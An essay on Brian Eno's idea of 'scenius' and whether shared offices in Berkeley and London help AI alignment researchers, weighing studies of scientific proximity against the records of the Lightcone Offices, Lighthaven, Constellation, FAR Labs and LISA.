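# Scenius and shared research hubs in AI alignment

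## What scenius means and how it became an argument for research hubs

Scenius is the musician Brian Eno's word for the communal form of genius, the intelligence and intuition of a whole cultural scene. Eno had painters and pop musicians in mind. People who run research offices now use much the same idea, usually without the word, to explain why researchers should sit near one another. In AI alignment, donors now help pay for several shared offices because of this argument.

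AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them, even when the systems are more capable than their makers. The field is young. Outside the large AI companies, small nonprofits and independent researchers living on grants do much of the work. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on how the field might organise itself, describes these groups' coverage of the problem as somewhat disjoint. Many of the field's early people and much of its early money came from two overlapping movements. One was effective altruism (EA), whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and the other was the rationalist community, which formed around online writing about how to reason well. Nonprofits have opened shared offices for these researchers, mainly in Berkeley and London. Both places are now hubs, where an unusually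 large share of the field lives and works. Whether it makes sense to build hubs deliberately depends partly on how scenes affect the people in them.

### Eno's word

Eno's earliest printed account of the idea appears to be a letter to the musician Dave Stewart about a documentary he hoped to make, which Eno (1996) included at the back of his 1995 diary, *A Year with Swollen Appendices*. He told Stewart that he had coined "scenius" a few years earlier because he was fed up with the art-history view that gifted individuals appear out of nowhere and show everyone else the way. He added that the philosopher James Ogilvy had already used the word in a book, so the diary is probably not its first appearance in print. A reader's comment under Synthtopia's *Brian Eno On Genius, And "Scenius"* traces the word to a 1993 London conference through another of Ogilvy's books, but gives no title or page.

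Eno's letter argued against what he called the "Big Man" theory of history, in which a few brilliant or terrible men change events while working in heroic isolation. He argued that gifted people draw on a "continuous toing and froing of ideas and imitations and misconstruals", and that new things become thinkable when they suddenly become technically possible, though he thought it would be stupid to claim that everyone contributes equally. His examples were Russia between 1905 and 1915, Dada in France, American experimental music around 1960, punk, the psychedelic scene of the sixties and, more loosely, the adobe style in the American Southwest and the growth of the internet.

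Several of these would be hard to house in one building. Eno described the psychedelic scene as Anglo-American, so it spanned an ocean, and his list of ingredients includes small contributions "made in isolation". In the letter, he was arguing about who deserves credit for cultural change, and he did not say where people should work.

He returned to the theme in a talk at the Sydney Opera House, which Burns (2009) dates to 29 May of that year. His list of contributors now also included collectors, curators, theorists and people who knew what was fashionable, all part of what he called an "ecology of talent". He said that the geniuses were the few individuals who were still remembered, and that all of them had come out of a fertile scene.

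### Kelly's essay and Camp 4

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, brought geography into the idea of scenius in *Scenius, or Communal Genius*, which he published on his blog, The Technium, in 2008. He named four conditions that nurture a scene. The first is mutual appreciation, in which the group applauds risky moves and friendly competition goads the shy. The second is the rapid exchange of tools and techniques, in which people show off inventions as soon as they have them and then share them in a common language. The third is the network effects of success, in which everyone in the scene claims each hit or broken record and draws strength from it. The fourth is local tolerance for novelties, which keeps the outside world from pushing back too hard against the mavericks. Network effects of success depend on an earlier success, so they cannot explain how a scene gets its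 first breakthrough.

His examples include the Bloomsbury Group, the Inklings and the Algonquin Round Table in literature, as well as Paris in the 1920s, New York's Soho lofts and Burning Man. From philosophy and science he took the Vienna Circle, the Lunar Society, Silicon Valley and MIT's Building 20, a shabby building where engineers improved radar. He also mentioned Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and Lockheed's Skunk Works, which people often class as corporate scenius.

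Kelly discusses Camp 4, a campground in Yosemite, at length. Climbers who had trained in the Alps discovered the valley's granite walls in the 1930s, and by 1941 they had a permanent camp on its north side. Many stayed all summer, often illegally, with little money and plenty of time. They improvised their own equipment, techniques and ethics. Over the next sixty years, by Kelly's account, climbers there invented most of modern rock climbing.

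Camp 4 was bland and dusty, but unlike other campsites, it couldn't be reached by car. Campers had to carry everything in on their backs, which filtered out "a lot of wannabes", and without cars, the people who did come stayed around. Kelly credits both effects and has no way of separating them. If the filtering mattered more, the camp's results came largely from who joined, and the same climbers might have done nearly as well based in another valley.

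Kelly wrote that every start-up and university would like its offices to be a scenius, and that countless cities have tried to recreate Silicon Valley but very few have come close to succeeding. A scene depends on the right early pioneers, a place that is open but not too open, and some flash of excitement at the start, and he concluded that "You just can't order this." He thought the most anyone can do is avoid killing a scene that already exists, by not formalising it, not moving it to better quarters, and keeping accountants, architects and do-gooders away. When floods in 1997 led a company to plan lodges on the Camp 4 site, climbers fought successfully to get the campground onto the Register of Historic Places.

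### Four premises

Advocates of hubs seldom write out the steps between Kelly's essay and a funded office. There are four of them.

1. Scenes produce breakthroughs: a large share of important work comes out of them.
2. Proximity is a cause: the members did better work because they lived or worked close together.
3. Proximity can be bought: a funder who leases a building, subsidises the desks and chooses the tenants can create the kind of closeness that helped. *Kelly denies this premise.*
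4. Alignment is the kind of field that gains from it.

The claim that scenes produce breakthroughs is too easy to support with examples. OSV, a venture firm whose newsletter surveyed the writing on scenius, predicts that five minutes of research on any legendary artist or thinker will turn up a milieu. That is probably true, but five minutes would also turn up a milieu for most obscure artists, so having one does not distinguish legendary artists from obscure ones.

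That difficulty becomes serious with the second premise. To know whether working together helps, one has to compare how often groups succeed together with how often they succeed apart. The comparison can be rewritten as follows:

P(success | together) ÷ P(success | apart) = (odds that a successful group worked together) ÷ (odds that any group did)

As an invented example, suppose nine in ten celebrated groups worked in one place. If nine in ten of all groups did so, including forgotten ones, then groups that worked in one place succeeded no more often than the rest. If only half of all groups did, they succeeded nine times as often. The comparison therefore depends on the forgotten groups, which a list of famous scenes leaves out. Such a list cannot supply the share of celebrated groups that worked in one place either, because its compiler was looking for scenes. Most failed scenes leave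 no record. Kelly mentions that innumerable art scenes begin and quickly vanish, but his essay does not try to count them. For most of the history on his list, close daily collaboration at a distance was barely practical, so the share of all groups that worked in one place was probably high, and their success rate correspondingly closer to that of other groups. Eno had complained that history remembers a few individuals and forgets the scene around them, and a list of great scenes similarly omits the scenes that came to nothing.

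*Project idea: challenge groups for alignment researchers*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to alignment. It recommends forming small peer groups of driven researchers, and its main evidence is a group that included the YouTuber MrBeast. He and four others, all with ten or twenty thousand subscribers, talked almost daily for a thousand days about what makes a good video, and all of them passed a million subscribers within a month of each other. A passage quoted in the post concludes that luck played little part, but the post does not consider how many other groups of small YouTubers talked every day without succeeding. The example is also an odd argument for a shared building, because the group met on Skype.

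Some failures of alignment hubs are on record. In *Fundraising for Mox coworking and events in SF*, Austin named Lightcone Offices, Atlantis, Solaris AI and, arguably, Wytham Abbey as event or coworking spaces that had failed or were failing. To his credit, he did this while raising money to expand Mox, a space he had launched weeks before. His list doesn't establish a failure rate, but it is more than the histories of Bloomsbury provide.

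Even a full count of the failures would not explain why the successes happened. In a 2012 essay that OSV summarises, Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about how science works, thought that Renaissance Florence seems to have made its artists better, whereas Los Alamos gathered physicists who were already exceptional. He suspected that many supposed cases of scenius are more like Los Alamos. He also suggested that Florence's artists may have arrived early in a field that patrons and new techniques had opened up, when there were many major advances to make and few competitors. And he warned that an apparent cause of a scene, such as mutual appreciation, can be a consequence of it, because people who are doing well find it easy to appreciate each other.

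Kelly's flat denial that proximity can be bought looks too strong, because his own examples include Bell Labs and the Skunk Works, which companies set up on purpose. But those companies also hired people and gave them problems to work on, which makes the two labs look more like Los Alamos than Florence. Their results may therefore owe more to hiring than to proximity, so the cases that best support the third premise do little to support the second.

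Others have answered Kelly more directly. In *Conjuring Scenius* (2020), the business writer Packy McCormick granted that any one attempt may fail but argued that, out of enough attempts, a few will succeed. That is a reasonable case for funding many cheap attempts but a weaker one for funding a single expensive building, and a field as small as alignment can't make many attempts. The futurist Alex Steffen, writing about online collaborations, thought that scenes need hard work from a core group and that failed efforts at peer-based social innovation outnumber successful ones by orders of magnitude.

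The fourth premise has stronger support. A researcher at a three-person nonprofit has few colleagues and an independent researcher has none, so a shared office gives them the nearby peers that a university department or large company already provides. Mox, the San Francisco space that Austin was raising money for, lists twelve public programme partners, most of them small organisations, and hosted fifteen private offices in its first year. The field's incentives provide a second argument. AFFINE, a project set up to give alignment researchers room for slower thinking, holds in its retrospective that funding and status reward legible output within months, which steers newcomers towards reachable problems and away from foundational ones. If so, a protected space would serve as Kelly's tolerant buffer. It would need patient funders as well as a building, though, and a busy shared office could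 easily bring back the pressure for quick results.

There are two reasons to doubt the argument for hubs. If Nielsen's idea of a frontier explains Florence's success, then early workers in a young field should do well wherever they are, and people will credit the hub for success that came from good timing. Austin himself also raised the possibility that most of the interesting work in San Francisco happens inside the AI companies, which may leave less for an outside space to do.

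### Who uses the word

Few documents that argue for alignment hubs use the word "scenius". The clearest explicit case comes from Fractal, a New York community group, and addresses EA groups in general. On the EA Forum, Tyler, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, announced a programme to help local networks turn their group chats and meetups into a "walkable campus" with shared housing, classes and gathering places. The post cites the history of scenius and says its conditions, including close proximity and a culture of lively collaboration, can be replicated, which directly contradicts Kelly. One of the post's four examples is the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, whose co-founder Paul Graham, according to Austin, refused to offer start-ups coworking space. Tyler's motive was also partly personal, after burning out in earlier EA work and finding life near friends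 easier to sustain. Fractal also ran a course on scenius, and in Fractal NYC's *Session 0 Notes* one participant complains that the literature is often too vague and asks for specific tactics.

Most hubs make the case in their own words. Mox describes its theory of change as good infrastructure and "a high density of collegial interactions". Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call for proposals for hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, attributes their value to peer collaboration and the work done between scheduled events. In *Today is a big day for Foresight*, written on the day of the Berlin hub's official launch, its manager, Royes, promised "the intentional scheduling of serendipity", although Kelly had written that the serendipitous ingredients of a scene are hard to control. Royes shares some of Kelly's caution, warning that nobody can build a community for its own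 sake, because people turn up when they are working on something hard and need others who understand it.

The fullest account from inside such a place is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of the Oxford group where Nick Bostrom and colleagues did early work on AI risk. Much of the account resembles Kelly's. Sandberg credits the institute's tolerance for eccentrics and its protection from university bureaucracy. The institute offered short contracts and extended perhaps 30 per cent of them, which filtered people much as the walk to Camp 4 did. In 2021 it left a labyrinthine office building for a converted school shared with other nonprofits, where the planners meant the lunch room to mix people from different organisations, though staff missed the old whiteboards. The institute closed in 2024, which Sandberg blames on neglected relations with the university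 rather than on the move. One member said an administrator who copied its structure would be running a cargo cult, and doubted that anyone could reproduce the institute this way because it had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture.

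## What studies of scientists and inventors show about working close together

Studies of people who had little say in who sat near them give better evidence about proximity than any list of famous scenes. Experimenters have assigned people to places at random, a university has moved researchers to clear asbestos from its laboratories, and a co-working space has filled vacant rooms from a waiting list. Some of these studies find large effects of closeness and one finds none, but they measure different things. The evidence is good that closeness helps people meet new collaborators, fair that it lets them pick up knowledge from neighbours they never work with, and mixed on whether it raises the output of people who already have colleagues and projects.

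### Meeting new collaborators

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomised who met whom at Harvard Medical School. The school was offering up to $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening symposia. The 402 participants went to randomly chosen rooms of about 30 or 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes either standing by posters of their own ideas or walking round looking at other people's. Everybody later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so pairs from the same room had little advantage over other pairs except the chance to talk.

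Pairs who shared a room went on to apply for a grant together 0.28 per cent of the time, compared with 0.16 per cent for pairs who came on the same evening but sat in different rooms. That is a rise of 75 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 112 per cent), but it rests on very few people. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, and Boudreau and colleagues calculate that about eleven would have done so anyway, so the meetings account for about eight. Reviewers gave the same-room applications much the same scores as the others, so there was no sign that the meetings led to better proposals. The result is interesting because these people already worked for Harvard or its hospitals, mostly within a few miles of one another, yet many suitable partners had apparently not met.

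In *Engineering serendipity* (2020), Lane, Ganguli and colleagues followed participants in the same experiment for six years, using badges that had recorded who interacted with whom. Pairs with some interests in common wrote more papers together after meeting (an estimated 1.2 more), while pairs from the same field wrote fewer and cited each other less, which Lane and colleagues put down to competition. The direction of the gain is more believable than its size, since an average of 1.2 extra papers looks too large to take literally when any two members of the Harvard faculty have a 0.06 per cent chance of publishing together in a given year.

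The best study of sharing a building, which is much closer contact than an evening event, is Catalini's *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018). It uses the removal of asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris. From 1997, a separate public body moved laboratories around the campus in waves, often at short notice and with little regard for what the scientists wanted. Catalini matched 39,527 publications to the labs' changing locations and compared each pair of labs before and after a move. During the study period, 383 pairs came to share a building and 248 pairs stopped sharing one.

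Labs that came to share a building were 3.5 times more likely to write a paper together, though from a low base, since only 0.4 per cent of lab pairs collaborated in any given year. Little changed in the first two years after a move. Moving labs apart had no significant effect. Catalini reasons that collaborations should have faded after a separation if closeness mattered mostly by making joint work easier. They should have survived if it mattered mostly by helping people discover each other, because scientists who already know each other can telephone or take a train. The estimates for separated labs are noisy, but they fit the second explanation better.

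The two experiments in mixing people, one deliberate and one accidental, gave different results on who gains. At Harvard, the extra applications came mainly from pairs in the same clinical area. In Paris, the gain was clearest among labs that had previously cited different literature, and it was indistinguishable from zero for labs that were already similar. The time available may explain the difference. The Harvard researchers had a month to write a proposal and needed a partner they could understand at once, whereas the Paris labs had years. Lane and colleagues also find that common knowledge matters more for quick collaborations than for slow ones.

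Catalini's study also shows why counting only new partnerships can overstate a building's benefits. During the moves, labs worked more with their new neighbours but reduced their work with labs elsewhere on campus by a larger amount, so the share of campus collaboration that crossed lab boundaries fell overall. Before the asbestos work began, the campus had arranged its labs by field, and labs in the same building were 2.75 times more likely to collaborate than labs in different buildings. During the moves, the difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 14 per cent. This suggests that much of the original pattern was a selection effect.

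### Learning from neighbours

People can also learn from neighbours they never write papers with. Catalini looked for this by comparing the labs' reference lists, excluding joint papers. Five or more years after becoming neighbours, two labs were about 20 per cent more alike in what they cited, while labs that had separated became less alike. This convergence is both a knowledge spillover and a loss of variety, and the reference lists cannot show which mattered more.

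In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) studied a five-storey co-working building in the United States that housed 251 technology start-ups between August 2014 and January 2017. Of the settings studied, it is the most like an alignment office. As rooms fell vacant, they went to start-ups on a waiting list, so tenants had little say over their neighbours, and pairs who ended up close together were no more alike than other pairs. Roche and colleagues tracked which web technologies the start-ups adopted, such as tools for tracking errors or visitors. They counted a possible spillover each time a start-up began using a tool that another start-up on its floor already used.

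Being within 20 metres of another start-up, about two offices away, raised the chance of adopting one of its tools by 2.5 percentage points. Beyond 20 metres the effect vanished, even on the same floor. Kitchens and sitting areas extended the range to about 30 metres for pairs whose shortest walking route passed through one. The effect was strongest where start-ups had many competing tools to choose from, as one would expect if people were passing on experience that is hard to get from a website.

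It was also strongest between start-ups that differed in their markets, existing technology and team make-up. Those start-ups were less likely to attend the building's weekly lunch together, but when they did, they were especially likely to adopt each other's tools. This closely matches the rapid exchange of tools that Kelly listed among his conditions for a scene. Start-ups with a moderately diverse set of neighbours were more likely to raise a seed round or more than a million dollars, but only if they went to the lunches. This finding is weaker than the rest because founders chose whether to attend, and sociable founders may be better at raising money anyway.

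The study covers one building, where about 35 per cent of the tenants closed or left each year. Its main measure records whether a start-up copied its neighbour's software, but not whether the software was any good.

### Raising each other's output

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, which *Nature* published the following year, asked whether teams produce more original work when their members are close together. They analysed 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. To measure originality they used a disruption score, which depends on how later work cites a paper:

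D = (later papers citing only this paper − later papers citing it and its references) ÷ (both of these + later papers citing only its references)

A score above zero means that later papers citing the paper tend not to cite its sources as well, which Lin and colleagues take as the mark of a breakthrough. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, and the 2001 human genome paper scores slightly below zero.

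Among papers whose authors all worked in one city, 28 per cent scored above zero, against 22 per cent when the authors were on average more than 600 kilometres apart. Much of that gap comes from differences between the teams. It shrinks to 20.4 against 19.5 per cent when Lin and colleagues control for field, period, team size, the individual authors and other factors. The remaining difference is small, and teams still chose for themselves whether to work at a distance. According to a VoxEU column on remote work in science, the chance of a breakthrough drops by around 2 percentage points when team members work in different places, though its writers doubt that this relationship is stable over time.

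The study counts a team as "onsite" if its members work in the same city. A team split between the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon qualifies, because both universities are in Pittsburgh. Although the study is often cited in favour of offices, it is therefore evidence about whether alignment researchers should move to Berkeley or London, and hardly about whether they should rent desks in the same building once they get there.

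The evidence on who does what is more persuasive. In 89,575 papers with declared author contributions, the same scientists helped conceive the research 63 per cent of the time when their team was in one city and 51 per cent of the time when it was remote. In remote teams, two authors with very different citation records were less likely to conceive research together than two with similar records (23 per cent against 33), while in one-city teams the difference hardly mattered. If the pattern is causal, working in the same city helps junior researchers most, since they otherwise get the technical tasks.

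The evidence above is about people who share a project. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer Effects in Science*, tested whether good colleagues raise the output of the people around them. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities, and physics, chemistry and mathematics each lost more than a tenth of their scientists. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody. Waldinger followed the scientists who remained, using data from 1925 to 1938, and compared those in departments that had lost people with those in departments that had not. He found no evidence that losing colleagues lowered their output, even when the colleagues were outstanding.

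This is the strongest evidence against the idea that just being near brilliant people makes a researcher more productive. But Germany in the 1930s was an unusual place to do science, and people in the same department work less closely than people who share a room. The study also looks at what happened after colleagues left, and Catalini's separated labs suggest that some benefits of closeness last after people move apart. If the scientists who stayed kept the contacts and ideas they had gained, a study of losses would understate how much their former colleagues had helped them. Students fared worse than established scientists. In an earlier paper, *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that doctoral students whose departments lost eminent professors had weaker careers later. That agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding about junior authors, though losing a supervisor is a much greater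 loss than losing a neighbour.

### When a close-knit group gives up too early

These studies treat the spread of knowledge as a benefit. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a mathematical model to argue that spreading knowledge can also do harm, because a group that shares everything can be misled all at once.

1. Each scientist can use an old method, whose success rate everybody knows, or a new one, which may be better or worse.
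2. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better and runs some trials.
3. Scientists see their own results and those of the people they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. They choose again, and the process repeats.

The second step is dangerous because trials of the old method provide no evidence about the new one. If everyone abandons the new method, there will be no further evidence that could persuade them to return to it.

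A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the old method works half the time, and the new one works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. In truth it is 60. A success is then 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the new method is the better one, and a failure is 1.5 times as likely if it is the worse one. So each scientist's odds that the new method is better change by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × 1.5^(successes − failures)

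Four scientists, Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, all begin with odds of 2, so each tries the new method five times. By bad luck, they get nine successes in twenty trials instead of the expected twelve. In one version, everyone sees all twenty results. In the other, they form a line, and each sees only their own results and those of their immediate neighbors.

| | Successes in five trials | Odds if everyone sees everything | Odds in a line |
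|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Cleo | 3 | 0.89 | 3.0 |
| Dan | 3 | 0.89 | 4.5 |

In the fully connected group, all four see two more failures than successes. Their odds fall to 2 ÷ 1.5² = 0.89, which is below 1, so they all return to the old method for good. In the line, Ada and Ben give up the new method, but Cleo and Dan keep using it because they have not seen Ada's bad results. If everyone who uses the new method from then on gets the average three successes in five, Ben returns to it in the fourth round and Ada in the seventh.

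The chance of a first round bad enough to make the fully connected group quit is about 13 per cent. For the line it is under 3 per cent, because Ada and Ben's ten trials and Cleo and Dan's ten trials would both have to go badly. But the line is slower. With ordinary luck, the connected group would have been confident in the better method after one round. In Zollman's simulations, sparse networks were also slower but more often right. In a later paper he suggested that something similar had happened in medicine. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, researchers largely dropped the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers. He also showed that stubbornness can have the same effect as sparse contact, since people who begin with strong opinions keep testing a method after others have given up.

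Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They reran the model with many different settings and found that sparse networks have a noticeable advantage only when learning is hard, with few scientists, few trials and two methods that are nearly as good as each other. Otherwise the connected group is about as reliable and reaches an answer sooner. In the example above, if each scientist runs twenty trials per round instead of five, the connected group's chance of quitting in the first round falls from 13 to about 3 per cent, which leaves little for the line to improve on. Rosenstock and her co-authors concluded that reducing contact between scientists is generally bad advice.

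### What carries over to alignment

The argument that working close together introduces people applies best to alignment, although it supports events at least as well as permanent offices. At Harvard, one evening was enough to start some collaborations, and in Paris, distance did not clearly end existing ones. A field that mainly wanted to introduce people could therefore fly them in for a few weeks. Many alignment researchers also already read the same forums and attend the same events, which makes them more like the Paris labs that gained little from sharing a building. On that evidence, an office would do more by seating alignment researchers near people from neighbouring fields than near each other. The Harvard result suggests the opposite, so this is a guess, but an office could easily test it by assigning desks at random.

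Learning from neighbours is harder to judge, because its value depends on whether people copy the right things. A start-up that adopts a poor error tracker from the office next door will probably notice within weeks, but an alignment researcher who adopts a poor research agenda may not notice for years, since nobody can yet check directly whether a method will keep working on systems far more capable than today's. Roche and colleagues' measure would count both as spillovers, as would a survey asking members of a shared office whether they had learned something useful from their neighbours.

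Alignment may also fall within the narrow range of cases where Zollman's worry applies. The field is small, and on its more theoretical questions informative trials are few and hard to interpret. Work with quick, repeatable tests, such as measuring how often a monitor catches a model's misbehaviour, looks more like the easy cases in which Rosenstock and her co-authors found that more contact is better. Zollman's model cannot settle whether the worry applies to alignment, because it assumes that every trial clearly succeeds or fails, and trials in theoretical alignment work often do not. The model describes one way the conformity that some researchers report in Berkeley could do damage, but it is not evidence that damage has occurred.

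The hardest problem is measuring how good the work is. Lin and colleagues found that as the distance between authors grew, papers became less disruptive but collected more citations, so remote work looks worse by one standard measure and better by another. Quality is even harder to measure in alignment. Much of the work appears as forum posts or stays inside companies, where counts of papers and patents miss it, and a widely cited paper may have done nothing to make an AI system safer. Even if an office randomised its desks and kept perfect records, it would be hard to tell whether its members had done better work or just more of it.

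## What the Berkeley and London offices did and what they reported

The alignment offices' published records are much less detailed than the studies of Paris laboratories or American start-ups. They are mostly attendance figures, budgets and testimonials, often written to raise money. The most candid account came from the managers of an office that was about to close.

### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021. They were for people from EA and the rationalist community who worked on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, had decided that an online forum would not be enough because he thought people would need to talk in person, quickly and at length, to do good research, respond to crises and handle high-stakes negotiations over AI.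 To test demand, Lightcone rented rooms from WeWork and had the offices running within three weeks.

In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the space, including guests and partygoers. About 100 had more or less permanent access. Each month, rent cost about $70,000, food and drink $35,000, and contractors $5,000. Lightcone's staff also put in time worth roughly $75,000 a year. Lightcone paid about one and a half times as much rent as it needed to, because it spent a year looking for a permanent home and wanted to be able to leave within two months.

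The offices closed in March 2023. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace gave members rather different reasons.

Habryka mainly doubted the value of what the offices were speeding up. He had assumed that the surrounding network of EA, rationalist and alignment groups was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had been losing faith in that for some time, and lost more when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor, collapsed in late 2022. He also believed that the network had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that some alignment research had helped make AI commercially attractive. By January 2023 he thought the chance that he was doing harm was too high to justify the money and effort. This is not an argument against proximity, since a more productive office would have worried him more.

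He also worried about the offices themselves. He thought that money, status and the arrival of two sought-after offices had made the Bay Area's inner circles worse, and he feared that his own office had entrenched a social hierarchy based on little that he cared about. He had felt strong pressure to keep out interesting but socially awkward people and had given in, which he called "probably a terrible mistake". He wrote this in October 2022, before the FTX scandal, so he was not reacting to it. He also warned that he might just dislike seeing his social world become more professional, and be inventing sophisticated reasons for that dislike.

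Pace doubted that the office had done enough. He saw few new projects between people without a long history together, and he thought members did little to invest in one another. Exceptions included a series of maths talks and the teams working on shard theory, an attempt to explain how values form in a mind as it learns. He also found it hard to experiment with an office, because once he had promised people desks, his job was mostly to keep out of their way.

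Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organisations based there and 13 other people, for about 45 minutes each. The interviews made him more hopeful about similar projects because he heard of "a number of positive effects" he hadn't known about, though he did not list them. He had run the office and still missed these effects, which suggests that managers' impressions are a poor guide to an office's effects, good or bad.

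Pace may also have looked too early. The Paris labs Catalini studied changed little in their first two years as neighbours, and the Lightcone Offices were open for only nineteen months. Alignment projects are often shorter than laboratory ones, so researchers might team up faster, but a lack of new partnerships in that time is weak evidence that none would have formed later.

The offices fell short on two of Kelly's conditions for a scene, mutual appreciation and tolerance for mavericks. Habryka had kept some mavericks out. The offices also filtered people differently from Camp 4, which few climbers would have chosen for its comforts. The Berkeley office provided free meals, and Pace suspected that some newcomers to the wider network had simply noticed how freely it handed out resources. For the last year he had admitted people largely because they were in good standing with EA organisations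 and funders, and he had come to doubt that this selected people who did great work. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or were working out how to be rewarded for it.

### Lighthaven

Lightcone had meant to move the offices into the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley property it was renovating. Instead it turned the inn into Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet that mainly hosts conferences and residential programmes. Only 10 to 20 people work there permanently, including Lightcone's staff. Lightcone describes the campus as more curated than the offices but also less insular, because large events bring in people from neighbouring communities.

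Lightcone also charges for most things. It accepts that this will prevent some worthwhile arrangements, but thinks it makes relationships "a lot less weird and sycophantic". That is plausible, because people who rely on a host's goodwill for a free desk have much more reason to flatter the host than paying customers do. During the closure, Pace wrote that he would prefer something like an "ongoing festival" with a small office for independent researchers, and he later thought Lighthaven came close.

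The change fits the evidence that collaborations can start in a single evening. But most visitors leave after a few days or weeks, so there is less of the slower learning between neighbours that Roche and colleagues found among start-ups.

According to Lightcone Infrastructure, Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned $3.2 million. Customers therefore covered almost 90% of the cost, which shows that organisers value the venue but doesn't show whether the events improve anyone's research. The campus is still at risk because Lightcone's other work depends on donations. If Lightcone raised less than $1.4 million for 2026, Habryka expected to close it and start selling Lighthaven. By June, Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed just under $1.46 million raised.

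### Constellation and FAR Labs

Constellation, the other sought-after Berkeley office, began as a project of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and is now independent. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $3 million for the office. People from roughly 20 organisations used it at the time. Some of Open Philanthropy's staff worked there, which gave the funder an unusually close view of what it was paying for and a personal interest in keeping the office open. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — General Support* records a later grant of $3.2 million.

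Constellation's office has grown. Its older job advertisement, *Operations Generalist*, gives the size as over 100 people a week, and a 2026 listing gives it as over 200. As of November 2026, Constellation had an interim chief executive and described its work as placing talented people in important jobs, supporting founders, helping organisations grow, and bringing the field together. Besides providing desks, it runs Astra, a five-month fellowship that pairs newer researchers with senior advisers, and its staff support fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI.

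People get in through these programmes or through what Constellation calls general hosting, which is for "select individuals and teams". An older Constellation page, *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*, mentions fees for hosted workspaces. Constellation therefore combines a large resident population with a programme of events and fellowships, which Lightcone separated.

FAR Labs opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, the month the Lightcone Offices closed. Its parent, the research nonprofit FAR AI, had been one of the three organisations based at Lightcone. In an early call for members, FAR AI said the office had about 30 people, mostly from four organisations, and that it aimed for 40 to 50. It gave organisations priority over independent researchers, who arguably benefit most from working around other people.

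FAR AI wanted members' dues to pay for the office's daily operations and grants to pay for programmes, workshops and visitors. Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $1.7 million over three years for FAR Labs. The office was still taking members in November 2026, when FAR AI's *Supporting innovation in trustworthy & secure AI* offered free visits of up to four weeks and longer memberships priced to cover costs. Free short visits introduce people at little cost and avoid most of the dependence that troubled Lightcone.

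### The case for London

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. Its residents have included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. It also hosts training programmes such as ARENA, which teaches technical skills.

LISA's founders include the two directors of MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors and places cohorts in Berkeley and London. In Berkeley, MATS participants spent two and a half months at the Lightcone Offices. Pace thought this was too big a commitment to people he barely knew, and would have preferred to meet them at a four-day workshop and then invest in a few. In London, LISA hosts the MATS extension, in which participants continue their projects after the main programme.

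In its funding proposal, LISA argued that London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. Many capable people there wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. Britain had also set up an AI safety institute and had more favourable immigration rules for researchers. Policymakers and researchers in London worked within half an hour of each other.

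The argument about people who cannot move is the most convincing, because it holds even if London is not as good as Berkeley. For someone with a partner in London and no US visa, the alternative to a desk at LISA may be working from home. The argument from company offices is weaker, because staff at nearby AI companies may not visit LISA, and those who do may be unable to discuss their work. LISA also hoped for access to government, and got it in at least one case. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, BlueDot reported working with a civil servant who regularly used the office and could talk to researchers there directly.

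LISA charges long-term residents varying rates and admits a limited number of short-term visitors for free. Its directors and an advisory board made up of the heads of member organisations decide who joins. They look for humility, curiosity, "cultural fit", and either a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference.

The founders knew that a shared office might encourage groupthink. LISA planned to host many different research agendas to "decorrelate failure", and expected some of them to fail. The reasoning is sound if the agendas are independent. With five independent agendas, each with a one-in-five chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. That chance falls to 20 per cent if all five depend on the same assumption and so succeed or fail together.

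The admission process works in the opposite direction. Current members help choose new ones, MATS mentors supply references, and a test of cultural fit tends to favour people who resemble existing members. Residents eat lunch and dinner together and can easily come to share assumptions, even when their projects are nominally different. LISA also presented housing only AI safety professionals as an advantage, although the Paris and start-up studies suggest that people may learn more from neighbours who are less like them.

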